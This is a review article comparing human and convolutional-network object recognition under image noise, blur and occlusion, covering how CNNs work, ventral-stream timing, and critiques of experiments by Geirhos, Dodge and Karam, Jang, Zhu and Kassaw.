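# Why noise, blur and occlusion hurt convolutional networks more than human vision

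## The networks, the visual system and the three kinds of image damage

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that sorts images into categories by applying the same small learned filters across the whole picture, layer after layer. During the 2010s the best CNNs matched people at naming the main object in a clear photograph, but they did much worse than people when researchers added noise to the photograph, blurred it or covered part of the object. This gap interested vision scientists because CNNs were also the best available working model of the part of the brain that recognises objects, so the gap may mean that the brain has something the model lacks.

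The finding concerns standard CNNs, meaning networks trained only on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million mostly clear photographs in a thousand categories. The largest recent models, trained on far larger collections of web images, have closed most of the accuracy gap with humans. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the best of these models match or beat the best human observers even on newly invented distortions.

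### How a CNN turns pixels into a category

A digital colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, its weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. For a single colour grid *I* and a 3-by-3 filter *w*, the output at position (x, y) is

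F(x, y) = Σ w(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j), with i and j running from −1 to 1.

A 3 × 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. Over uniform grey, the weighted sum of the pixels is zero. Where a dark strip of value 50 on the left meets a bright strip of value 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. The grid of the filter's outputs, called a feature map, shows where the vertical edges are. Each layer applies many filters and produces one feature map for each.

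Two simpler operations usually follow. Rectification sets negative outputs to zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of a map, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The filters of the next layer take these smaller maps as input, so they respond to combinations of edges, and filters further on respond to parts of objects. Near the end of the network, the units are no longer arranged in a grid, and each one receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has one unit per category. A formula called softmax turns the outputs into positive scores that add up to one, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

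The network learns its weights by classifying labelled images. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the design to neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel found "simple" cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar at a particular angle and position, and "complex" cells that still respond when the bar shifts. Fukushima built both into a program in 1980. CNNs became popular after 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier systems in the ImageNet recognition contest.

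ImageNet has separate categories for more than a hundred breeds of dog, but most people would label them all "dog". In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) therefore sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories and added up a network's scores within each one. People and networks then choose from the same 16 categories, and random guessing is correct 6.25% of the time.

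### Feedforward and recurrent processing

Standard CNNs are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through the network once, from input to output. They use the same number of processing steps for easy and hard images. A recurrent network has extra connections that let it process one image over several time steps. Lateral connections carry a layer's output back into the same layer at the next time step, and feedback connections carry it to an earlier layer.

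Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward one. Copying its layers once for each step and laying the copies end to end produces a deeper feedforward network that computes the same thing. So in principle, feedforward networks can do anything a recurrent network does in finite time. The paper describes the benefits of recurrence as practical. A brain can reuse the same neurons at every step instead of growing new ones, a system with fewer weights may learn from less data, and a recurrent system can spend longer on a hard image. Blaming a CNN's failures on missing recurrence is therefore a claim only about feedforward networks of a given size and training.

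### The ventral stream and the argument from speed

Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas. Signals from the retina pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus, enter the cortex at area V1, then continue to V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges within a small part of the visual field, while IT neurons respond to complex combinations of features over a much larger part. Researchers often treat each convolution-and-pooling stage of a CNN as a rough stand-in for one of these areas. The layouts are similar, and there is evidence that the activity matches too. Lindsay describes a 2014 study of macaque monkeys in which a network's last layer best predicted the activity of IT neurons, and the layer before it best predicted activity in V4.

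Neurons in the visual system also connect laterally within each area, and most pathways between areas run in both directions. Many researchers still modeled the system as feedforward because it is fast. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds (ms) and asked people whether each contained an animal. Brain signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 ms after the picture appeared.

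DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, combined such results with recordings from neurons in monkeys. Each area along the stream begins to respond about 10 ms after the previous one, and at about 100 ms, activity across much of IT differs from object to object. A weighted sum of the activity of a few hundred IT neurons over about 50 ms is enough to identify the object. Excluding the time it takes to make a response, they estimate that recognition takes under 200 ms, which leaves little time for signals to travel up the stream, return and travel up again. They call this recognition at a glance "core object recognition" and adopt the simplest hypothesis, that it needs no feedback between areas.

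They acknowledge that loops inside a single area can act in less than 10 ms, so the timing does not rule out lateral recurrence. They also expect the visual system to use feedback in noisy or ambiguous conditions and in heavy clutter. Some theorists give feedback a central role for this reason. In their accounts, higher areas form a provisional interpretation from weak evidence and guide how lower areas process faint or hidden edges. Rajaei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, place occluded objects outside core recognition. The argument from speed rests mostly on clear pictures and is weakest for damaged ones.

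Experimenters who compare people with feedforward networks try to limit feedback in the human visual system. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed each image for 200 ms, then immediately showed a backward mask, a noise pattern that cuts short further processing of the image. This reduces feedback but does not eliminate it. The first signals reach IT about 100 ms after the image appears, so some feedback could begin while the image is still on the screen.

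### Noise, blur and occlusion

Noise adds a random number to every pixel. For Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, the experimenter's dial is the standard deviation. For uniform noise it is the width of the range from which the values come. A third dial is the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR), the share of the image that is signal. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, blend an object image *S* with a noise image *N*:

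T = w · S + (1 − w) · N

Here *w* is the SSNR, which runs from 0 (noise only) to 1 (no noise). Lowering it strengthens the noise and fades the object. At full strength, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 42.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If an object is 100 units brighter than its background, an SSNR of 0.25 reduces that difference to 25 units, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 32.

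The pattern of the noise matters as well as its strength. In spatially independent noise, each pixel's random value is unrelated to its neighbours', so the noise looks like television static. Averaging removes much of it, because the mean of 16 pixels' noise values varies only a quarter as much as a single value. In spatially correlated noise, neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together in cloud-like patches, which remain after local averaging and can be as large as parts of the object. Jang and colleagues made correlated noise by breaking photographs down into coarse to fine waves, then keeping the average strength of each wave and randomising its position.

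Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A pixel at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blurring kernel in pixels and sets the strength of the blur. Blur removes fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and leaves coarse shape (low spatial frequencies). The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the image, since a 5-pixel blur removes far more detail from a picture 100 pixels wide than from one 1,000 pixels wide. For human viewers, it also depends on the distance to the screen.

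Occlusion hides part of an object, and experimenters vary its severity by changing the share of the object's area that is hidden. Hiding the same share can be harmless if it covers an elephant's flank but ruinous if it covers the head. Some experimenters delete pixels by painting them over with the background colour, and others put a real or drawn object in front. Deletion leaves fragments with misleading outlines and nothing visible to account for the missing parts. An occluding object adds its own edges and textures, which can mislead a classifier, but it also lets a viewer see why part of the target is missing. The viewer can use knowledge of the occluder to account for the missing or altered features, a kind of inference known as explaining away. People also tend to perceive a partly hidden object as whole, which psychologists call amodal completion. Li and colleagues, who test it with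 a benchmark of pictures covered with squares, circles and stars, note that even infants show it.

These settings have no common unit, so the damage from a 5-pixel blur can't be compared directly with the damage from an SSNR of 0.4. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose human difficulty as the common scale. They convert human accuracy at each setting into log-odds, subtract the average for undamaged images and divide by the standard deviation for undamaged images. In the data they analysed, people scored significantly above chance in 54 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength, so a network's failure in the other 11 is not evidence of a human advantage.

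### Accuracy, drop and threshold

Papers use "robustness" for at least three quantities. One is accuracy at a fixed level of damage. Another is the drop in accuracy from clean images to damaged ones. A third is the recognition threshold, the level of damage at which accuracy crosses a set value, often 50%. On the SSNR scale a lower threshold is better, because the observer needs less signal to reach that accuracy.

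These quantities can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. The accuracies below are invented.

| SSNR | 1.0 (clean) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96% | 92% | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| System B | 80% | 78% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

At an SSNR of 0.6, A is ten percentage points more accurate than B. But A has lost 16 points from its clean score and B only 10, so B is more robust when measured by the drop in accuracy. Linear interpolation between the points puts the threshold for 50% accuracy at 0.45 for A and about 0.33 for B, which also favours B. For 75% accuracy, the order reverses, with thresholds of about 0.58 for A and about 0.73 for B.

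Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested networks on 15 types of image damage at five strengths each. They scored each network's errors relative to AlexNet's, which they set at 100, so lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper CNN, scored 76.7. But it also made fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When they subtracted each network's clean error before comparing, the improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets disappeared, so the newer networks had become better at recognising objects in general but not at withstanding damage.

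Accuracy on clean images can also mislead when comparing networks with people. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found that the CNN VGG-16 was more accurate than their human observers on noise-free images, 89.9% to 80.5%. With a small amount of uniform noise, the network's accuracy fell to 44.0%, while the observers' fell only to 75.1%. Here people did better both in how little accuracy they lost and in how accurate they were under noise, so either measure gives the same result.

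### From a gap in accuracy to a missing mechanism

Lindsay states the usual inference from such results, that the steeper decline of CNNs suggests "biological vision has mechanisms for overcoming degradation". This is a reasonable guide to what to look for, but it doesn't establish any particular mechanism, because a standard CNN differs from a person in many ways and the gap alone doesn't show which difference is responsible. Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, adds a related caution about confusing necessary with sufficient conditions. Even if an ingredient makes a network robust, people may get their robustness another way.

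Four explanations compete, and more than one could be true.

- People have spent years looking at things through rain, dusk and foliage, whereas a standard CNN has seen mostly clear photographs.
- Standard CNNs rely on different image features from people, in particular the fine texture that Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, suggest may account for their weakness under noise.
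- Feedforward networks lack the lateral and feedback connections with which the brain might clean up or complete a poor first impression.
- CNNs omit much of the processing in the retina, the lateral geniculate nucleus and V1, such as the adjustments for local brightness and contrast that take place before recognition begins.

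## Laboratory comparisons of humans and networks under noise and blur

Before anyone had compared networks with people on degraded images, Dodge and Karam, in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on images with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of file compression. Blur and noise did the most harm. The damage might have destroyed the information needed to recognise the objects, or the information might still have been there and the networks could not use it. Researchers had to show the same kinds of images to people to find out, since people should fail too if the information was gone.

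### Dog breeds seen online

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, to tell apart ten breeds of dog chosen because they are easy to confuse. Participants first browsed 250 clear photographs, 25 of each breed. They then classified 50 clear photographs as a check, and finally the test images. They had no time limit and could look at the example photographs throughout.

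Dodge and Karam added Gaussian noise to half of the 200 test photographs and Gaussian blur to the other half, each at five strengths. The noise had standard deviations from 40 to 200, on a brightness scale with a maximum of 255. They went that high because people in a preliminary test were still accurate at 100. The blur had standard deviations from 2 to 10 pixels.

The three networks, VGG16, Inception version 3 and ResNet-50, had already been trained on the thousand ImageNet categories. Dodge and Karam replaced the last layer of each with ten new units, one per breed, and trained these on the same 250 clear photographs. They also made a second version of each network by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train a finished network on new data. Half the images in each round of fine-tuning had noise or blur of random strength.

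People averaged 92.9% accuracy on clear photographs, and the networks did about as well. People were far more accurate than the networks on noisy or blurred photographs, and fine-tuning the networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. People's accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise.

The test procedure probably exaggerated the gap between people and networks. To stop people from remembering a clear version of a test image, Dodge and Karam showed each image at its strongest level of damage first. If the answer was wrong, they showed the image again later with less damage. If it was right, they assumed that the person would also recognise every milder version. Varied guesses could therefore raise a person's score. Someone who picked a breed at random each time would be right 10% of the time at the strongest level, but would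 get credit for 41% of images at the mildest, after five tries. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that gives the same answer at every level gains nothing from extra tries, and under heavy damage the networks tended to repeat one or two breeds.

In a follow-up study, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested eight people in a laboratory, showing each image for 100 ms, too briefly for an eye movement. They used eight easy categories, such as elephant and flamingo, and people scored 99.3% on clear images. People again far outperformed networks trained only on clear images. Networks fine-tuned on damaged images came close to human accuracy at most levels of damage but fell short at the strongest ones. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain that remaining difference, because everyone had only one try at the strongest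 level. Dodge and Karam caution that simple colour cues may be enough to identify such easy categories, so a harder set might have shown a larger gap.

### Twelve distortions in a dark room

In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues controlled the size of the image on the retina, the brightness of the screen and the attention of the participant, which online experiments mostly do not control. Observers sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, 123 cm from the screen, where each picture covered three degrees of the visual field (about the width of two fingers at arm's length). Each image appeared for 200 ms after a fixation mark, followed by a noise mask for another 200 ms. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories.

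The study covered twelve kinds of image manipulation and 82,880 trials. Besides adding uniform noise and blur, the researchers removed colour, swapped colours for their opposites, lowered contrast, removed everything but fine detail, and rotated the image. Two more manipulations altered the waves that make up a picture. One shifted their positions at random, and the other gave every picture the same mix of wave strengths. The last three were eidolons, distortions that displace parts of the image so that it seems to melt. Five or six people took part in each experiment, except the one on colour removal, which had three. The networks were standard versions of VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, with no training on distorted images.

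People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People had a small advantage with low contrast and with both changes to the waves, and a larger one with noise, blur, removal of coarse shape, rotation and all three eidolons.

An earlier paper by Geirhos and colleagues, from 2017, compared the same noise data with older networks. The researchers first reduced each picture to 30% contrast, then shifted every pixel by a random amount. At a noise width of 0.1, which means shifts of up to a tenth of the range from black to white, people's accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points. GoogLeNet's fell from 81.7% to 34.0%, and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%.

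In the same data, people were right 45.6% of the time at a noise width of 0.35. The networks fell to about the same accuracy at widths of only 0.06 for AlexNet, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.10 for VGG-16. On this measure, people tolerated between 3.5 and 6 times as much noise as the networks.

The networks differed a good deal from one another. VGG-16 remained about as accurate as people as contrast fell, and at 1% contrast, where people were guessing, it was still right 17.5% of the time.

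### Answers that collapse onto one category

Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. Accuracy alone would not reveal this. One test image in 16 showed a bottle, so a network that always answers "bottle" scores 6.25%, the same as random guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the answers, which is a measure of how evenly they are spread over the categories. If p(i) is the share of answers that go to category *i*, the entropy in bits is

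H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i), with i running from 1 to 16.

The entropy of an observer's answers is highest, at 4 bits, when they are spread evenly over all 16 categories. Answers split equally between "bottle" and "dog" give 1 bit, and a single repeated answer gives 0. The test contained equal numbers of images from every category, so an unbiased observer should stay near 4 bits even when guessing. The researchers calculated entropy for each person separately before averaging, because pooling the answers could have hidden individual biases, such as one person's habit of guessing "cat" and another's of guessing "boat".

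As the images got worse, the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories, while people's stayed spread out. In the 2017 data, at a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of images and GoogLeNet for 86%, so the entropy of their answers was at most about 0.7 and 1.2 bits. VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. The favoured category also changed with the type of damage. ResNet-152 favoured "bottle" in uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" when the researchers shifted the waves that make up the image.

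People did not show the same collapse even when noise made the task equally hard for them. Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks at equal accuracy by giving people much noisier images. With little or no noise, when both were right about 80% of the time, they mostly confused the same categories. At about 46% and 17% accuracy, their errors were very different because the networks had already begun to favour a few categories.

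The networks were also not choosing "bottle" by a narrow margin over other categories. The supplement to the 2018 paper includes a second entropy, calculated over a network's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet categories on a single image. It is high when the scores are spread out and low when one or a few categories dominate. As noise increased, this entropy rose at first, as it should when the evidence gets weaker. At some of the highest noise levels it fell again in all three networks, which means they were becoming more confident as the images got worse.

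As a simple remedy, Geirhos and colleagues also tried flattening a ResNet-50's scores and drawing its answer at random in proportion to them, instead of always taking the top category. This made the answers more varied, but at a noise width of 0.1, where people were about 75% correct, the network's accuracy fell below 10% by the time its answers were as varied as theirs.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) explain part of this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that a network's output often drifts towards a constant as images become less like the training data. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and then usually adds fixed numbers called biases. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar images matched the weights poorly, so the signal from the image shrank from layer to layer until the biases determined most of the output. The biases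 are the same for every image, so the output became nearly the same too.

This would explain why the answers stop depending on the picture, but it fits the rest of the evidence less well. Kang and colleagues found that the constant output was usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the image, which depends on how common each category was in training. For a network trained on ImageNet, that guess would spread the scores thinly over a thousand categories. Adding up the scores within the 16 broad categories would then favour "dog", which covers more than a hundred breeds. Geirhos and colleagues instead found networks that answered "bottle" with growing confidence. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to fool a network, and strong pixel noise may act in a similar way. Dodge and Karam had suggested this in their study of dog breeds,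 where they compared noise and blur to a known attack that uses a single pattern to push a classifier towards the same wrong answer on any image.

### Two kinds of noise in opposite order

Jang and colleagues compared spatially independent noise, which looks like television static, with spatially correlated noise, which looks like clouds. In their first experiment, 20 people saw 800 greyscale photographs for 200 ms each and chose among 16 categories. They did this once for each kind of noise, in separate sessions, and half started with each kind. The images had ten levels of SSNR, the share of the image that is signal, from 0.05 to 0.75. The researchers tested eight standard networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, on all 800 photographs at 20 SSNR levels. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of each person and each network to find the SSNR at which accuracy reached 50%.

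| SSNR needed for 50% accuracy | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of 20) | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks (average of 8) | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed less signal than the networks in both kinds of noise. Correlated noise was harder than independent noise for people, but the reverse was true for seven of the eight networks.

This reversal is more informative than the size of the gap, which depends on many details that have little to do with how vision works, such as how long people see the image, how tired they are and how well they know the 16 categories. Changing any of these should move a person's thresholds for both kinds of noise in the same direction. If the networks were just a less sensitive version of human vision, they would need more signal than people for both kinds of noise, but the kind that is harder for people would also be harder for them.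 The reversal suggests that networks and people use the image differently. Jang and colleagues had not expected the reversal, since local averaging can remove much of the independent noise.

The researchers did not match the two kinds of noise for strength. They argue that this doesn't matter, because people and networks were tested on images made in the same way. That is mostly right, but the reversal depends on the strengths they chose. An SSNR of *w* corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of w / (1 − w), so people's thresholds were 0.34 in independent noise and 0.46 in correlated noise, and the networks' were 1.15 and 0.81. If the correlated noise had been more than about 40% stronger, the networks' threshold would also have been higher in correlated noise than in independent noise, and the reversal would have disappeared. If it had been more than about a quarter weaker, people's threshold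 would have been lower in correlated noise, as the networks' was.

Comparing networks with people separately for each kind of noise avoids this problem. The networks needed about 3.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio that people needed in independent noise, but only about 1.75 times in correlated noise. Making one kind of noise stronger would raise the thresholds of both people and networks by roughly the same factor, so these ratios would barely change. The networks were therefore especially vulnerable to independent noise, regardless of the strength the experimenters had chosen for it.

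Dodge and Karam found a similar reversal between noise and blur in their tests with dog breeds. This evidence is weaker because five steps of blur are not necessarily equivalent to five steps of noise.

Neither reversal shows that the networks had the wrong architecture. After Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on noisy images, it was less accurate with correlated noise than with uncorrelated noise, as people are.

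### Were the comparisons fair?

Differences between people and machines can come from how an experimenter tests them. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) re-examines a study that had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until people could only just recognise the object. Reducing the images further lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but the accuracy of computer models by only 14. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the models lacked. But they had selected the images by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, reducing these further lowered the network's confidence in the right answer by 99 points.

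Under their checklist, researchers should isolate the property they want to study, give people and machines equivalent conditions, distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary, test whether findings hold in other settings, and avoid treating human vision as the standard. The experiments on noise and blur do well on some of these points and badly on others.

People outperformed standard networks even when they saw images for only 100 ms, or for 200 ms followed by a mask, so long inspection cannot be the main reason for the gap. With unlimited time, a person can look at an image again, which a standard CNN cannot do. Dodge and Karam's first participants took a median of six seconds over each clear photograph in the initial check.

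Short exposure is a weaker control than it seems, because people can keep processing an image after it disappears. Dodge and Karam's follow-up used no mask to interrupt this processing. Geirhos and colleagues did use a mask, but its contrast was lower for uniform noise than for blur because they increased it partway through the project.

Human accuracy also depends on the time allowed for an answer. In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) left each image on the screen and had 148 people respond at a beep 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after it appeared. Accuracy was near chance at the earliest beep and rose with time at every level of noise and blur. People did better still in practice trials without a deadline. The result of comparing people with a network therefore depends on the deadline, and a short enough one can make people score below almost any network.

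Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's scores within each of the 16 everyday categories and ignored the outputs that belonged to none of them. Ignoring those outputs helps the networks, since it removes hundreds of possible wrong answers. Adding up the rest could bias the networks towards categories with many labels, such as "dog", but this can't explain why their answers collapse onto a few categories. Jang and colleagues used narrow categories such as "tabby cat" and took the highest of the 16 scores, and their networks still answered "hare", "cat" and "couch" too often under heavy noise.

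Geirhos and colleagues took their test photographs from the ImageNet training set, so the networks had already learned the correct labels for the clean versions. This probably raised the networks' accuracy on clean images and may have made their decline on degraded images look steeper. Jang and colleagues tested networks on photographs that were not in the training set and still found a large gap between humans and networks, so the gap does not depend on using training images.

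People's advantage might come from practice with poor viewing conditions. Geirhos and colleagues answer this objection with eidolons, distorted images of a kind they consider people very unlikely to have seen before. At a medium strength of one eidolon distortion, people were right 75.3% of the time and the networks 38.3%. This is good evidence that people can cope with a distortion they have never seen in that exact form. It is weaker evidence that experience played no part, because the inventors of eidolons designed them to resemble how objects look in peripheral vision, which people use all the time.

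Dodge and Karam tried to make up for the difference in experience by fine-tuning, and criticised the 2017 experiments for omitting this step. But their own fine-tuning set had only 250 photographs in the first study and 200 in the second, and each round of training reused the same photographs with different noise and blur. This is very little compared with years of human experience, and the networks' remaining deficit may be due to the small size of the set. Geirhos and colleagues later trained networks from scratch on many more distorted photographs, and these networks outperformed people on the distortions they had been trained on.

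Most of the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues had only five or six observers, all students and one an author of the study. In the noise experiment, each observer gave 1,280 answers, 160 at each noise level. Five observers together gave 800 answers per level, enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% to within about four percentage points. This design measures those people well but gives little information about how much people in general differ. The same noise lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points for the observers and by between 46 and 51 for the networks, so ordinary differences between people are unlikely to matter much.

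Crowdsourced experiments reach more people than laboratory ones but give researchers less control. Dodge and Karam removed the data of one participant who scored 8% on clear photographs, slightly worse than guessing. Subramanian and colleagues excluded 45 of their 193 participants for responding too far from the beep. But they found little difference between online and in-person results in a similar task with small images, which suggests that careful screening can make online data usable.

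The number of photographs also matters. Dodge and Karam tested noise on 100 photographs and blur on another 100, so a few unusual dog photographs could affect the result, however many people took part. Geirhos and colleagues drew a new random set for each observer from more than 213,000 photographs.

Researchers chose how much to degrade the images based on human performance. Dodge and Karam extended their noise scale because people were still doing well, and Jang and colleagues set their highest SSNR for people at the level where a pilot group had reached its best accuracy. Ranges chosen this way show where people outperform networks, but may miss images on which networks do better, such as the low-contrast pictures that VGG-16 could still partly recognise.

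The most serious weakness concerns the checklist's requirement to isolate one property. Funke and colleagues illustrate the danger with 23 puzzles, some of which involve judging whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that small feedforward networks did poorly on these same-or-different puzzles, while a network with an attention mechanism did not. They concluded that feedback was probably important for solving such puzzles. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a deeper feedforward network, and it reached high accuracy on all 23.

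The noise and blur experiments cover a wider range of networks, from the eight-layer AlexNet to the 152-layer ResNet-152, so their results do not depend on one small network. But every standard network tested lacked both feedback connections and substantial training on damaged images, so the experiments cannot distinguish which of the two was responsible for the failures.

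## Laboratory comparisons under occlusion

Noise and blur degrade every part of an object, whereas occlusion removes some parts completely and leaves the others unchanged. Averaging therefore cannot recover a car's wheel hidden behind a tree. The tree also adds its own edges and textures to the image, so an observer has to recognise the car from its visible parts while ignoring those edges and textures.

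### Vehicles behind pasted objects

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over photographs of vehicles. In 77% of the 500 test images, these objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle. The researchers fine-tuned three CNNs already trained on ImageNet, using 4,049 photographs of uncovered vehicles in five categories: aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car and motorbike.

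| Accuracy | Uncovered | Heavily covered |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |

The conditions favoured people in some ways. The 25 participants, recruited online, had unlimited time, and a red box showed them where the target was, while the networks' images had no box. But people had a harder task, because they typed the name of the object without knowing that there were only five categories.

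The human score of 93.3% excludes 5,359 of 24,700 usable responses, which Zhu and colleagues discarded because they fitted either none of the five categories or more than one. Counting all of these as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%, which is still higher than that of all three CNNs. This would be too harsh, since the networks could not give an answer outside the five categories. People therefore did better than the CNNs in this experiment, but by an uncertain margin.

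### Natural occlusion and vision transformers

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, criticised this test for its few categories, unrealistic scenes and older networks. They built a larger test, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), from about 88,000 images cropped from videos. It covers 23 kinds of object, such as parrots, tigers and zebras. Other things in the scene often hide these objects naturally, and labels show whether none, up to half or more than half of the object is hidden.

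They tested older and newer CNNs and several vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and, at each layer, updates its description of every patch with information from the others. A calculation called attention sets how much each of the others contributes. In principle, this lets the network combine the visible parts of an animal behind a fence and give little weight to the fence.

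All the networks had been trained on ImageNet, and Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned them on uncovered IRUO images only. Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a set of 552, which had 184 at each level of occlusion. The researchers removed the two least accurate participants to estimate the best accuracy possible on these images.

| Accuracy | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
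|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin (transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 (newer CNN) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 (older CNN) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

A version of Swin that also learned from blended pairs of training images came within three percentage points of human accuracy at every level of occlusion. With more than half of the object hidden, the difference of 2.8 points amounts to about five of the 184 images, too few to establish a human advantage. Swin had the same ImageNet pre-training as the CNNs, so a larger collection of photographs does not explain its lead over them. Because Swin has no lateral or feedback connections, its results show that a feedforward network can come close to human accuracy on natural occlusion, even when people have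 plenty of time to look.

On IRUO, the CNNs were much less accurate than people, but occlusion caused only a small part of the gap. ResNet-50 trailed people by 18.6 points when nothing was hidden and by 21.3 points when more than half of the object was. Kassaw and colleagues note that all the networks lost accuracy at about the same rate, so a network's score on uncovered objects largely predicted its score on covered ones. But in the vehicle experiment, VGG16 did very well on uncovered objects and lost 32 points when they were covered. IRUO is good evidence that CNNs recognise covered objects less accurately than people do, but weak evidence that covering an object reduces their accuracy much more than it reduces people's.

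The images that people saw were also easier than the rest of IRUO. Kassaw and colleagues left out small and blurry images, choosing the size and blur cutoffs so that the best networks would score about 90% on uncovered objects. On the full test set, Swin was 59.7% accurate when more than half of the object was hidden. Nobody measured human accuracy on those images.

### Fences, leaves and other diffuse occluders

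Fences and foliage cover an object in many thin pieces with gaps between them, which Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion. They imitated it by drawing grey grids and slanted lines over uncovered images, and compared these with solid grey boxes. Five new participants labelled 50 images each. At the highest occlusion level (70% to 90%), Swin nearly matched people on images with solid boxes, but its deficit was about nine percentage points larger on those with grids or lines.

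A second experiment, with five more people, used evenly spaced squares between 1 and 16 pixels wide. Swin fell furthest behind people when the squares were 4 pixels wide or smaller, perhaps because its own patches are 4 pixels wide. A large occluder fills whole patches, which the network can ignore, but small squares put a mixture of object and occluder into almost every patch.

That explanation applies to transformers, the only networks these experiments compared with people. In the version published in 2026, Kassaw and colleagues conclude that diffuse occlusion is especially hard for CNNs, but the experiments did not measure how far CNNs fall behind people. Flat grey grids are also a crude substitute for leaves, which have texture and vary in depth.

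### The colour of the occluder

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew horizontal lines across the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs. They kept the shape and position of the lines the same and changed their colour, using black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene.

Participants saw the first photograph for 150 ms, then a mask, then a second photograph with nothing covered. They judged whether the two objects were of the same kind. The researchers excluded people who scored below 75% overall or failed too many attention checks, leaving 165 in the final analysis.

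| First photograph | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| No lines | 93.0% |
| Black lines | 87.4% |
| Object-coloured lines | 87.1% |
| Scene-coloured lines | 85.5% |

Lines of every colour lowered accuracy, but the differences between colours were small. Accuracy was reliably lower with scene-coloured lines than with black ones, by 1.9 percentage points. King and colleagues also conclude that scene colours harm people's accuracy more than object colours do, but that 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

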